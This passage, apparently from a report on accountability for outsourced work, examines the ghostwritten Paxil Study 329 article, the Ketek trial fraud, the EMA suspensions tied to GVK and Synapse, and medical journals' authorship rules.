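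All but two of the 22 named authors, Oakes and McCafferty, were outside researchers. At least ten of these outside researchers made no recognisable contribution to the text, judging by the drafts and the notes in their margins. Some had treated or recruited patients. One colleague asked for a clinician's name to go on the paper because she had spent so much time on treatment sessions "in the hope of some acknowledgment".

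Keller was the lead author, but he could not submit the manuscript until McCafferty signed a form releasing it. The investigators' contract made the data company property and barred publication without the company's approval. According to Murgatroyd, Keller learned of the 1998 position paper in February 2004 and emailed GSK to ask why they had called the study positive in 2001 if the company had thought it negative in 1998. If the email is genuine, Keller did not learn of the company's negative reading until almost three years after he had put his name to a paper calling the trial positive.

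### From the journal to the sales force

The manuscript went first to *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, which rejected it, and then to the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. At least one reviewer there noticed that the data did not match the strong claims, but the editor, Mina Dulcan, accepted the paper. It appeared in July 2001 with the conclusion that paroxetine "is generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". When McHenry later asked the journal about ghostwriting, the editors replied that, without a specific accusation of fraud, "it is not the role of scientific journals to police authorship".

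Another contractor, the public relations firm Cohn & Wolfe, had already read the trial more accurately. It had planned a media campaign around the article, but in March 2001 one of its staff wrote that "the study did not really show Paxil was effective in treating adolescent depression", and that the firm did not want to publicise this. She still asked for the proofs in case reporters called.

That August a GSK manager sent the article to the Paxil sales representatives with a memo about the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". American doctors may prescribe a drug for a use the FDA has not approved, but the manufacturer may not promote it for that use. GSK also attached reprints to its replies to doctors who asked about treating children. In 2002 doctors wrote more than two million Paxil prescriptions for young people, according to New York's attorney general, who sued GSK. It is unknown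 how many they would have written without the article.

McHenry and Jureidini measured how the article affected later research papers. They found 153 that discussed whether the drug had worked in Study 329. Of these, 68 repeated a false claim that it had, 54 would have left most readers with too favourable an impression, and 31 reported the result accurately.

### Going back to the patients' forms

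In 2015 an independent team published a new analysis of the trial. Its members included Jureidini and the psychiatrist David Healy, both long-standing critics of the 2001 article. The BMJ (2015) presented the analysis as the first it had published under Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials, an initiative that encourages the publication or formal correction of abandoned and misreported trials.

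The team tested efficacy on the outcomes specified in the protocol. To assess harms, it went back to the case report forms, on which trial staff record what happens to each patient. After negotiation, GSK posted about 77,000 pages of these forms with the names removed, according to Retraction Watch, a blog that follows retractions. The team had the original forms for about 94 of the 275 patients (34%), according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. It found adverse events on the forms that nobody had copied into the company's listings. It also found that the original researchers had mostly recorded suicide-related events as "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods.

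Neither paroxetine nor imipramine was "significantly different from placebo for any prespecified primary or secondary outcome", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* The paroxetine group had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and the imipramine group had more cardiovascular problems.

Nine of the 22 original authors replied that calling the trial misreported was "pejorative and wrong" by either 1990s or current standards. They said academics had written most of the report, with industry collaborating. The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015) reported that Keller also cited two outside experts who thought the original findings still stood.

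Their defence is stronger on harms than on efficacy. Deciding whether a note on a form describes a suicidal act or a bad mood takes judgement, and several of those judging had campaigned against the article for years. But the FDA had independently reached the same conclusion on efficacy in 2002. Regulators had also acted on harms long before. In 2003 both the British regulator and the FDA advised against giving paroxetine to under-18s with depression, and since 2004 its American label has carried a boxed warning about suicidal thinking in that age group.

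### The $3 billion settlement

In July 2012, before the reanalysis, GSK agreed to the largest health care fraud settlement in American history. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* breaks down the payment, none of which was assigned specifically to the journal article. One billion dollars was a criminal penalty, of which about $757 million concerned Paxil and another antidepressant, Wellbutrin. The remaining $2 billion settled civil claims about the promotion of a range of drugs, kickbacks to doctors, safety claims for the diabetes drug Avandia, and false price reports.

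The article was part of the criminal case. Prosecutors alleged that GSK "participated in preparing, publishing and distributing a misleading medical journal article" and withheld the two other failed trials. But GSK pleaded guilty to selling Paxil with labelling that was false and misleading about its use in under-18s. The department said that, apart from the guilty pleas, the claims were "allegations only", so no court ruled on whether the article was fraudulent. Murgatroyd (2026), in *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation*, overstates the plea by describing it as criminal liability for the article itself.

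GSK did not deny the Paxil charge. Hunton & Williams' *Health Care Fraud Alert* (2012) lists eight drugs over which the company publicly denied wrongdoing, and neither Paxil nor Wellbutrin is among them. A federal judge in Boston sentenced GSK on 5 July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). The settlement was with GSK alone, and STI, the professors and the journal paid nothing under it.

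It is hard to tell whether the penalty exceeded the profit. According to Murgatroyd's complaint, GSK took in over $1 billion from Paxil sales for adolescents in the three years after publication, but the complaint doesn't show how this figure was calculated. If the figure is roughly right, GSK took in more from Paxil sales for adolescents than it paid in criminal penalties for Paxil and Wellbutrin together.

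### What the integrity agreement demanded

GSK also signed a *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). These multi-year compliance agreements usually come with a fraud settlement. GSK's ran to the end of 2017, and several of its terms deal directly with what had gone wrong in Study 329.

GSK had to acknowledge its funding in every article about research it sponsored and keep posting study protocols and summary results on a public register. With limited exceptions, sales and marketing staff could not help design, run or publish the research. Named authors had to contribute substantially, approve the final version and disclose any financial ties to the company. GSK's policies also had to cover naming every contributor, including professional writers, and sharing results with each of them. The company had to tell the inspector general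 30 days before making any material change to its publication practices.

Under the agreement, an outside firm's staff could be subject to the same training and conduct rules as GSK employees if they dealt directly with doctors, or if they produced material that nobody covered by the agreement checked before release. People whom GSK did not expect to use for more than 160 hours a year were exempt until they passed that limit. Work on a single article could fall below it. At $17,250, the Study 329 manuscript would have taken fewer than 160 hours if STI charged more than about $108 an hour, although Laden also did other work on Paxil.

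Writers had a separate duty to certify their work on GSK's research articles, but only on articles where the person "is listed as an author or contributor", which by definition excludes ghost authors. Laden would have had to certify because the 2001 article named her, but a certificate that repeated the phrase "editorial assistance" would have been little use to readers.

Outside review was probably the strongest part of the settlement. GSK had to hire an independent firm to examine its practices, including those on research, publication and authorship. The firm reviewed the company's systems at least twice and a set of transactions each year, and the inspector general could add up to three further subjects annually. Both the firm and GSK had to keep their working papers and any drafts they exchanged, and hand them over on request. If the inspector general doubted a review, it could do its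 own at GSK's expense. The journal never had this kind of audit right. A reviewer who compared STI's contract with the printed acknowledgement would have quickly seen the problem.

GSK's board had to meet at least quarterly on compliance, and every director had to sign a yearly resolution stating that the programme was effective or explaining why it was not. The heads of research and medical affairs signed certificates for their own departments. GSK had to keep a log of internal complaints, and its suppliers' staff could use the anonymous helpline. A writer at a firm like STI could therefore have reported a misleading draft without going through the manager who had ordered it. Executives could lose up to three years of performance pay for serious misconduct, including by their subordinates.

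GSK was one of several companies to accept such terms. Reviews of medical communications had become standard in agreements that settled cases of unapproved promotion, according to Arnold & Porter's *Recent trends in corporate integrity agreements* (2013). In a conference poster, Babcock et al. (2013) examined four agreements from 2012 and found that they generally required strict authorship criteria, written agreements with authors, disclosure of funding and an assessment of whether a publication was needed.

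Both sources describe what the agreements contained, but neither measures whether companies published more honest articles as a result. This would be difficult to measure because GSK stated in the agreement that it had already adopted most of the publication rules before 2012, so any later improvement might have happened anyway. The agreement set detailed rules and required GSK to submit to outside review, and the reviewers' reports would be the natural place to look for an effect.

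The settlement did not affect the 2001 article, because its publication rules applied to studies that GSK started or finished after the agreement took effect. Study 329 had ended more than a decade earlier.

### Twenty-four years to a notice

Jureidini and McHenry had asked the journal to retract the article well before the settlement (Newman, 2010, *The rules of retraction*). Andrés Martin, then the journal's editor, finished an investigation in July 2010 and decided that no action was necessary. He consulted the authors, lawyers and the Committee on Publication Ethics, but the journal published no findings. Critics tried again in 2012, after the guilty plea, and in 2013, 2015 and 2023, when the editor, Douglas Novins, answered that the criticisms "do not merit retraction".

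The Brown Daily Herald (2013) reported that Brown University had also refused to support a retraction and pointed to its own review of Keller's role, conducted long before the settlement. Healy argues that this is the usual obstacle to retraction. In his experience, journals retract when a university disowns one of its researchers, but a company-sponsored trial has many authors at many institutions, any of whom might sue. Healy campaigns on the subject, but his argument fits this case, in which none of the 22 authors asked for a retraction.

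In August 2025 the journal was reviewing the article again, according to STAT's *Amid cries for retraction, a medical journal reviews a discredited, 24-year-old paper* (2025). Murgatroyd's complaint against the academy that owns the journal and against its publisher, Elsevier, is dated 8 September. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern, which warns that an article may be unreliable but does not retract it. This was the first notice of any kind on the paper. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* reported that both Murgatroyd and Jureidini credited the lawsuit. The timing supports them, although the review began before the complaint.

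The notice told readers that people had raised concerns and that a review was under way, but it did not describe the concerns. Peter Doshi, the *BMJ* editor who founded the trial-restoration initiative, called it "devoid of detail" and asked who was running the review and whether anyone would publish the findings. STAT's *Flawed study on the antidepressant Paxil came with a cautionary note* reported that readers also had trouble finding the notice. Healy says that the academy's website did not show it alongside the article, and that indexing services asked for a correction after Murgatroyd complained to them.

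Murgatroyd had sued under a District of Columbia consumer protection law, arguing that the defendants were selling a false product. Elsevier replied that he lacked standing and that a court order to retract would violate its First Amendment right to free speech. On 24 March 2026 Judge Robert Okun dismissed the case for lack of standing. The law covers things people normally buy for personal or household use, and Okun found that Murgatroyd had not plausibly shown this was true of a journal article, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026). Okun did not decide whether the article was misleading, and Murgatroyd may file again.

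Elsevier's free speech argument deserves more weight than its critics allow, because a judge who can order a journal to withdraw a misleading article could also order it to withdraw a sound one that a manufacturer dislikes. That is a reason to leave the decision to editors, but the editors still have to decide whether to retract. The critics rely on the journal's own standards. The journal says it follows the guidance of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which recommends retraction when there is clear evidence that findings are unreliable.

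The article does include the negative results in a table, as the editors argued in their older defence, and a careful reader could find them there. But only about one in five of the later papers that McHenry and Jureidini examined reported the result correctly, even though researchers wrote them and are presumably more careful than most readers.

The review appears unfinished. Healy wrote on 13 July 2026 that the journal had neither retracted the article nor explained why it should stand, and no report of a decision has surfaced since. He also wrote that a court had rejected the academy's claim against Murgatroyd for more than $100,000 in legal fees, and that Murgatroyd was preparing another suit.

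GSK was sentenced three days after the settlement was announced, and its integrity agreement expired years ago. In autumn 2025 the journal's website was still selling the article for $41.50. The article had 451 citations, up from 334 when the reanalysis appeared, though some of the newer ones are surely critical. Prosecutors could punish GSK because the law restricts how a company promotes a drug. They had no similar power over the journal, and the people who could have withdrawn the article would have had to admit their own mistake to do so.

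### The five questions

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use disclosed? | Partly | Readers could see who funded the trial and find Laden's name, but not her employer or the fact that she wrote the first draft |
| Does a named party answer? | For the marketing only | GSK pleaded guilty over Paxil, but its staff, Laden and the professors gave conflicting accounts of the article, and no one has accepted responsibility for its errors |
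| Can outsiders check? | Yes, after lawsuits and negotiation | Critics obtained drafts, contracts, testimony and patients' forms, though Healy says GSK's reports on the trial have since disappeared from its website |
| Did the consequence reach those who could have prevented it? | Partly | GSK paid and accepted outside inspection, while STI, the academic authors and the journal escaped any penalty |
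| Was the record corrected? | Not yet | After 24 years the journal added a notice that gives no reasons, and the article remains unretracted |

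## The Ketek safety trial and the inspection of outsourced research

Critics of Study 329 needed lawsuits and years of negotiation to see the records behind one journal article, but the FDA can send an inspector to the clinic that treated the patients and ask for their charts, even when the drug company hired another firm to run the trial.

The Ketek case shows what the power to inspect can and can't do. One doctor faked part of a large safety trial of the antibiotic. The contractor's staff noticed and warned the drug company, Aventis, which submitted the results anyway. An FDA inspector found the problem in a single visit, after the last patient had finished the trial.

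### Twenty-four thousand patients in one winter

According to *Ketek*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, FDA staff first reviewing the drug in 2001 worried about blurred vision and signs of liver damage in patients taking it, and the agency asked for another safety trial. Aventis responded with Study 3014, which compared Ketek with the established antibiotic Augmentin in ordinary doctors' offices. The trial enrolled about 24,000 patients at some 1,800 sites in roughly three months, to fit within one season of chest and sinus infections.

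As the sponsor, Aventis was legally responsible for the trial. It hired PPD, a contract research organisation (CRO), to monitor the doctors, and a commercial ethics board, Copernicus Group, reviewed the trial to protect the patients. *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2008), the published record of a hearing, gives the fees. Fred Eshelman, PPD's chief executive, recalled that PPD received about $20 million for its own work, or some $830 per patient, and about $8 million to pass on to the doctors. Copernicus made $375,000.

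Doctors received $400 for each patient. To enrol a patient, they phoned an automated line that assigned the patient to one of the two drugs. With each call, the system also notified Aventis's finance department to pay. Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator, compared the system to a cash machine.

The trial's protocol recommended no more than 50 patients per site. On 3 December 2001, with enrolment under way, Aventis told PPD that sites could enrol up to 500. It did not amend the protocol or adjust the monitoring to match, according to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to Sanofi-Aventis, Aventis's successor.

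### 407 patients in Gadsden

Anne Kirkman-Campbell practised alone in Gadsden, Alabama, and had never worked on an FDA-regulated study. She enrolled 407 patients, more than any other doctor in the trial and about 1% of the town's adults. Another site in Gadsden enrolled 12. The FDA's letter gives the dates of the visits she received.

| Date | Visitors | Patients enrolled | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
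| 29 November 2001 | PPD | 65 | The study coordinator, not the patients, had dated several consent forms |
| 17–18 January 2002 | Aventis auditor | 327 | Staff did not know which side effects they had to report |
| 18–21 February 2002 | PPD | 407 | Suspiciously similar blood results, a signature that did not match, bursts of enrolment |
| 1–5 April 2002 | PPD | 407, all finished | Ineligible patients and no proof that others had the disease |
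| 8–10 October 2002 | PPD and Aventis | 407, all finished | Preparation for the FDA's inspection |

Enrolment closed at the end of January, so only the first two visits could have kept patients out of the trial. Loveland told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the January auditor was on his first assignment for Aventis. The auditor had expected about 100 patients, and spent both days of his visit on consent forms. He asked for closer monitoring, but by then the doctor had only 80 patients left to enrol.

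Ann Marie Cisneros, a PPD monitor, was already suspicious when she visited Kirkman-Campbell's site in February. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled patients at times when her office was closed, and had enrolled her entire staff. No patient had dropped out. PPD's log of the phone line showed that on many days she had enrolled 10 to 15 patients or more, seconds to a minute apart. PPD found no side effects reported for her first 360 patients, although the trial's purpose was to count them. PPD told Aventis that her patients' blood results looked "so uniform as to potentially be the same sample", which would mean that she had divided one person's blood among several tubes.

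### The statistician and the memos

PPD asked for a conference call, which took place on 4 March 2002. According to Paul Chew, who later ran US research at Sanofi-Aventis, the minutes described the call as a discussion of scientific misconduct, so Aventis had understood what PPD was suggesting. The FDA later reviewed the resulting plan item by item.

Aventis asked a statistician how likely so many blood results were to match by chance. He couldn't decide what counted as a match, so he compared the Gadsden site with the two next-largest ones. One of them, site 096, had similarly uniform results, and he concluded that a "systematic pattern" in Gadsden was unlikely. But this comparison was only valid if site 096's data were genuine. When PPD checked against nine other large sites, site 096 stood out too, which suggested that Aventis might have two bad sites. The FDA found no evidence that Aventis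 looked into it.

He also checked the birth dates, because people who invent dates tend to favour certain digits, and found nothing odd. That test can catch imaginary patients, but it couldn't catch the real people who were listed as patients and never took part. Drug company sales representatives told Robert West, the FDA agent who investigated Kirkman-Campbell, that they had let her use their names to keep her business.

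Kirkman-Campbell explained the bursts of enrolment by saying that she had run out of the drug and enrolled people in blocks when they came back the next morning. The protocol required doctors to screen patients, enrol them and hand over the drug on the same day, so she was admitting a violation. Aventis's auditors waited until October to examine the mismatched signature. They decided it wasn't a forgery, partly because the two signatures were so different that nobody seemed to have tried to match them.

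The monitoring plan required checking 25% of patients' data against their medical records. By the March call, PPD and Aventis had checked 49 of the 407 patients, or 12%. Most of their remaining effort went into more than 125 "memos to file", which recorded each violation and sometimes explained it. An Aventis manager told the FDA that the memos served to train the doctor, then conceded there wasn't much value in training her once her patients had finished.

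Aventis sent the results, including the Gadsden data, to the FDA on 23 July 2002. Loveland testified that the study director's rule had been to submit the data unless there was reasonable proof of fraud. Loveland thought this was the wrong test. "Whether it is fraud or sloppy, it is not reliable," he said, and the FDA wants reliable data.

Chew said that Aventis had submitted the study in good faith. The company and PPD had phoned the site more than 165 times, he said, and FDA investigators, unlike a sponsor, could question the patients, many of whom turned out not to know that they were in a trial. That is a fair point about the difficulty of proving fraud, but a poor reason for submitting the data without telling the FDA that the company's own contractor had described them as suspect. Chew himself said that he wished Aventis had phoned the agency.

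### Who was supposed to tell the FDA?

Under US rules, responsibility depended on which obligations a contract listed as transferred. *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* (2001), section 312.52 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the rule in four steps.

1. A sponsor may transfer any or all of its legal obligations to a CRO, but it must describe the transfer in writing.
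2. If it transfers only some of them, the document must list each one. Any obligation missing from the list stays with the sponsor.
3. The sponsor's application to the FDA must name the CRO, identify the study and list the obligations transferred.
4. A CRO that takes on an obligation must obey the regulations attached to it, and the FDA can act against the CRO as it would against a sponsor.

Lack of privity doesn't prevent enforcement, because the contract between sponsor and CRO moves a public duty from one to the other, and the regulator can enforce that duty against whichever firm now holds it without being a party to the contract. There shouldn't be a gap between the two firms, because the sponsor keeps any duty not listed as transferred.

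Eshelman testified that PPD had to tell Aventis about doctors who broke the protocol, but had no authority to remove them or report them to the FDA. Aventis had kept those responsibilities. Section 312.56(b) requires a sponsor that discovers such a doctor to promptly bring the doctor into compliance, or else stop sending the drug, end the doctor's participation and notify the FDA. Aventis could put off the second option as long as it could say that it was still bringing Kirkman-Campbell into compliance, and each memo to file helped it make that claim.

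The rule did settle who was responsible. In its warning letter, the FDA wrote that Aventis, as the sponsor, was still responsible for proper monitoring even though it had contracted with PPD for the visits. Aventis had also run its own audits and joined some of PPD's visits, which made it hard to argue that monitoring was someone else's responsibility.

But it did not oblige the people who knew most to speak to the regulator. Joe Barton, a Texas congressman, asked Eshelman whether anything in the contract had stopped PPD from calling the FDA. Eshelman replied that nothing had, except possibly the confidentiality terms. Cisneros testified that after she left PPD, its lawyers phoned her twice to remind her of her confidentiality agreement. They advised her not to speak to the FDA without Aventis's approval and PPD's attorneys present.

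Cisneros had already phoned Copernicus, the ethics board, during her visit on 21 February 2002. Copernicus did have a duty to report serious problems to the FDA. A staff member typed a note of the call but did not pass it on. Cisneros remembered speaking to the president, Sharon Hill Price, who denied it. Copernicus opened the note in January 2008, the day before Price was due to meet congressional staff. The board also received 83 memos to file from the Gadsden site three months after the site closed, but did not read them because its policy was not to review protocol violations.

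The warning reached three organisations besides the clinic, and none of them passed it to the FDA. Aventis evidently knew how to report a doctor, because in June 2002 it reported two others from the trial for persistently refusing to cooperate.

### What the inspection changed

The FDA inspected the Gadsden site in October 2002 as a routine check on submitted data. Its inspector suspected that patients had been invented, and West opened a criminal case. The agency eventually inspected eight of the trial's sites and judged the data from four unreliable. Aventis had itself audited ten high-enrolling sites and found significant problems at every one. As far as Chew knew, Aventis never told the FDA about those problems.

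Kirkman-Campbell faced 21 criminal counts and pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud, for sending PPD a form about a nonexistent patient, number 26. According to the FDA, a court sentenced her in March 2004 to 57 months in prison, fined her $557,251.22 and ordered her to pay Aventis $925,774.61 in restitution. The restitution was more than five times the roughly $162,800 she had earned from the trial, at $400 a patient. Cisneros went to Congress because the sentence treated Aventis as a victim. She said of the fraud, "I knew it, PPD knew it, and Aventis knew it."

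In 2003 West urged the FDA's drug centre to inspect more sites and find out what Aventis had known, but nobody took up the proposal. The agency did not open a case against the company until March 2006, after Kirkman-Campbell, by then in prison, told West that Aventis had been aware of the fraud. Loveland took the evidence to federal prosecutors in June 2007, a month before the five-year time limit ran out. He could show that Aventis should have known about the fraud, but he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did, because the company had an answer to each individual allegation. A law that makes false statements to the FDA an offence without proof of intent covered only medical devices, so it did not apply to Ketek.

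The prosecutors declined instead because they thought a conviction for submitting the study was "highly unlikely", since the FDA had not relied on it and had approved Ketek anyway, on 1 April 2004. By excluding the bad data, the FDA had made it harder to punish the company that submitted them. Sanofi-Aventis received the warning letter in October 2007 and had 15 working days to reply. Neither that letter nor the hearing mentions any penalty for PPD or Copernicus.

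The FDA was also slow to exclude the doctor herself. In December 2007, four years after her plea, it was still offering her a hearing, in a notice addressed to a prison camp in Kentucky (FDA, 2007). Republican staff on the House committee calculated that the agency took an average of 38 months after a conviction to begin debarment, which bars a person from the drug industry. In February 2008 she was still legally eligible to take part in trials.

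The agency's claim to have ignored Study 3014 was disputed. Its commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, testified that the FDA had discounted the study before approving the drug, according to FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee*. Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearings, pointed out that the FDA's website listed the study among the information behind the approval, and von Eschenbach answered that the website was wrong.

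The FDA had asked for a large trial because it was worried about Ketek's safety. The trial turned out to be unreliable, and the agency approved the drug without a replacement. Chew said the agency had 14 other trials, a German patient registry and reports from about four million people who had taken Ketek abroad. John Dingell, who chaired the full committee, objected that doctors report only about 10% of side effects, so a shortage of reports was weak evidence that the drug was safe. In January 2006 a medical journal described three cases of liver damage in North Carolina patients who had taken Ketek. A year later the FDA withdrew its approval for bronchitis and sinusitis, leaving only pneumonia.

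### The 2025 guideline

Most drug regulators follow the International Council for Harmonisation's good clinical practice guideline for running trials. The council adopted the guideline's third revision, E6(R3), in January 2025. The European Union began applying it that July, and the FDA published it in September as guidance, which, unlike a regulation, does not bind companies.

The sponsor may still hand work to outside firms, which the guideline calls service providers, but it keeps the ultimate responsibility. Under the previous revision, from 2016, sponsors were already expected to oversee whatever their CROs subcontracted. E6(R3) gives more detail. Sponsors should put agreements in writing before the work starts, check that a provider is suitable, and have access to the information they need to supervise it, including information about work it has subcontracted. Providers should report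 incidents that could affect patients' safety or the results to the sponsor. Doctors who hire outside help for their part of a trial must also supervise it.

The larger addition is a chapter on data. Under it, sponsors and doctors should protect information from when it is recorded until it is destroyed, and use computer systems that they have tested for the purpose and that control who can log in. Systems should keep an audit trail, an automatic record of who entered or changed an item and when. The trail should cover automated actions as well as human ones, and nobody should switch it off. Sponsors should also know which important systems a trial uses and who is responsible for each.

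This probably would not have saved Study 3014. PPD did report to the sponsor, as is now expected under E6(R3), and the phone system logged the time of every call. Aventis gave the log to a statistician who, according to Loveland, did not know he was looking at a fraud indicator. He thought the speed of the calls meant the doctor was good with the phone system. Better records would help a later inspector, or a sponsor that wanted to detect fraud.

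### Two laboratories and a thousand medicines

A company that makes a generic drug has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the body absorbs its version to the same extent and at the same speed as the original, but it doesn't have to repeat the original trials. Showing bioequivalence usually takes a study of a few dozen healthy volunteers who give blood samples after each dose, and companies often hire a contract laboratory to run the study. A single laboratory may therefore have produced the key evidence for hundreds of medicines sold by different firms.

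GVK Biosciences ran such studies in Hyderabad, India. French inspectors visited in May 2014 and found that staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms, the heart tracings taken as a safety check, in all nine studies they examined, over a period of at least five years. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then reviewed more than 1,000 products that depended on the site, counting each strength and form of a drug separately. More than 300 had enough evidence from elsewhere. In January 2015 the agency recommended suspending the other 700 or so, and it confirmed the recommendation in May after companies asked it to look again.

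The decision was open to a serious objection. Heart tracings don't measure how much of a drug reaches the blood, so the bioequivalence results might have been sound. The EMA replied, in effect, that nobody could know this any longer, because if many employees had falsified one kind of record for years, the other kinds might be false too. The agency also said it had no evidence that any of the drugs had caused harm or failed to work. India's government was angry enough to postpone trade talks with the EU that August.

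Spanish inspectors brought the second laboratory, Synapse Labs in Pune, India, to the EMA's attention after finding irregularities in study data and serious weaknesses in the documentation and in the computer systems that handled the data. In December 2023 the EMA found that only 35 of the more than 400 medicines tested there for European companies had adequate support from other sources. It recommended suspending the rest and confirmed that recommendation in March 2024. National authorities could delay a suspension where patients had no good alternative.

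In neither case did the regulator have to show who had altered what, or why, because a company applying to sell a drug has to prove its case. If the records can't be trusted, the company has no proof, and the medicine comes off the market until it produces some. Loveland was working under criminal law, so he had to prove wrongdoing, and the same kind of evidence was not enough.

US law has a version of this for individual doctors, though it requires a finding against the doctor. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the FDA can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information. It then excludes the unreliable data and considers whether the remaining data still justify the drug's approval.

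Rejecting work because nobody can verify where it came from is harsh on buyers who did nothing wrong. Many of the suspended generics were probably fine, and their makers had to pay for new studies or lose the sales. But the rule puts the cost on the firm that chose the laboratory and could have inspected it, and regulators don't need a confession to apply it. It suits generics particularly well because a bioequivalence study is small enough to repeat, and the EMA made companies replace the evidence. Replacing the Ketek trial would have taken another winter and thousands more patients, so the FDA discarded the evidence and continued its review without a replacement.

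A buyer of written work could use the same rule. The city council in the flood example could refuse any chapter for which the agency can't produce notes and sources, without having to establish whether a chatbot wrote it. The council would need the right to see those notes and sources, and enough time to commission a replacement.

### What inspection misses, and what it costs

Inspection can keep bad data out of a regulatory decision, but it seldom protects the people in the trial, because inspectors usually arrive too late. Patients in Study 3014 took the drug for five or ten days, and the FDA inspected nine months after the last patient enrolled. At GVK, the manipulation had gone on for at least five years before inspectors found it.

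Inspections also cover very few sites. The head of the FDA's inspection division told Senate staff that the eight inspections for Study 3014 were far more than the usual one or two. An Aventis manager told Loveland that 18 of the trial's 1,826 doctors had significant problems. If those were the only bad sites and inspectors had picked at random, eight inspections would have had about an 8% chance of finding even one, and an even chance would have taken about 70. The FDA found bad sites in four of its eight inspections, which Chew believed was because it inspects the sites with the most patients. This also means that a careful cheat with 30 patients is fairly unlikely to be caught.

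West wanted the FDA to inspect every site with more than 100 patients, which would also have come to about 70 sites. He heard informally that the drug centre had declined because it lacked staff and money. The division head also told Senate staff that resources were short, and she called investigating drug companies a "losing game". Senator Charles Grassley was scornful of this, but her staff had many other trials to inspect.

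The private monitoring cost far more and did not make up for it. By Chew's figures, PPD and Aventis visited more than 900 sites, including nearly all of those with 15 or more patients, and made over 90,000 phone calls. Most visits came after the patients had finished. Sanofi-Aventis has since capped enrolment at each site until somebody has checked the first patients' data, and now visits soon after enrolment begins. These changes seem sensible, but the only account of how they work comes from the company.

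### The five questions

| Question | Study 3014 | GVK and Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use disclosed? | Partly: the FDA knew that it was an outsourced trial, but nobody passed on PPD's warnings before the FDA received the data | Partly: regulators knew which laboratory had done the work, but not how it kept its records |
| Does a named party answer? | Yes: whatever the contract with PPD did not transfer stayed with Aventis | Yes: the company that sells the medicine must be able to support it |
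| Can outsiders check? | Yes: the FDA could read the charts and question patients, though it visited only eight sites | Yes: inspectors could examine the laboratory's records, though they came years late |
| Did the consequence reach those who could have prevented it? | Partly: the doctor went to prison, Aventis's successor got a letter, and PPD and Copernicus seem to have paid nothing | Largely: companies lost sales of drugs tested at a laboratory they had chosen, whether or not they could have spotted the problem |
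| Was the record corrected? | Partly: the FDA said that it had discounted the study, but its website still listed it | Yes: suspensions applied until companies supplied sound data, with delays for essential medicines |

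## Authorship, disclosure and registration rules in medical journals

A journal editor who wants to know who wrote an article has to ask the people who signed it and has little power to check their answers, whereas an FDA inspector could open the patients' charts in Gadsden. Medical editors have been refining the questions they ask since 1985. Researchers have measured what happened after some of the changes, so the journals' rules are easier to judge than GSK's integrity agreement.

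### Four tests for an author

Many medical journals take their rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors of general medical journals. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. The person contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
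2. The person drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. The person gave final approval to the version for publication.
4. The person agreed to answer for all aspects of the work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Anyone who meets all four criteria should be an author, and anyone who meets fewer should appear in the acknowledgements with a description of what they did. Raising money, helping with the writing, or editing does not by itself make someone an author. The committee added the fourth criterion in 2013 (Pruschak and Hopp, 2022, *And the credit goes to …*), so only the first three existed when professors signed DesignWrite's articles.

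Because an author must meet all four criteria, a company could leave out its ghostwriter without breaking them. Suppose it hires a writer to turn a trial report into an article. She decides which results to lead with and drafts every paragraph, which satisfies the second criterion and arguably the first. But the company never sends her the final version to approve, so she fails the third, and never asks her to answer for the article, so she fails the fourth. The professor who suggested a few changes and approved the text then has a better claim to authorship than she does.

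The committee has tried to close this gap by warning against disqualifying colleagues from authorship by denying them the chance to meet the second or third criterion. But this protects only people who meet the first, and a sponsor can argue that a writer working from the company's own report did not interpret any data. Yet Sally Laden was working from a company synopsis when her draft of the Study 329 paper changed the number of primary outcomes from two to eight.

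A writer who fails the authorship test should still appear in the acknowledgements. The medical writers' associations are more exact about this than the editors. Under the *AMWA‒EMWA‒ISMPP Joint Position Statement on the Role of Professional Medical Writers*, authors should give the writer's name, qualifications and employer, describe the help, and say who paid for it. An acknowledgement like that would have told readers that DesignWrite employed the writer and that Wyeth paid. However, the statement's model sentence still includes "editorial support" as one possible description of the help, to be expanded as appropriate, and similar wording concealed a lot at both DesignWrite and STI.

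ICMJE advises editors to require written consent from everyone named in an article's acknowledgments, since readers may take an acknowledgment as an endorsement. This sensibly protects a colleague who disagrees with the paper, but it also lets a writer stay hidden by withholding consent.

Under the ICMJE recommendations, the authors together decide who qualifies for authorship. Disputes should go to the institution where they did the work, and editors should not settle them. McGill's unpublished inquiry into Barbara Sherwin and Brown's review of Martin Keller are examples of leaving these questions to institutions.

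### The industry's own guidance

Good Publication Practice (GPP) is a set of guidelines for publishing research that companies pay for. It first appeared in 2003, and *GPP 2022 Guidelines*, from the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals (ISMPP), lists revisions in 2009, 2015 and 2022. According to *What Medical Writing Means To Me*, an essay by one of GPP's developers, under the first version writers were supposed to consult the named authors before preparing a first draft and let all of them comment on an outline. Under DesignWrite's schedule, by contrast, the professor received the second draft.

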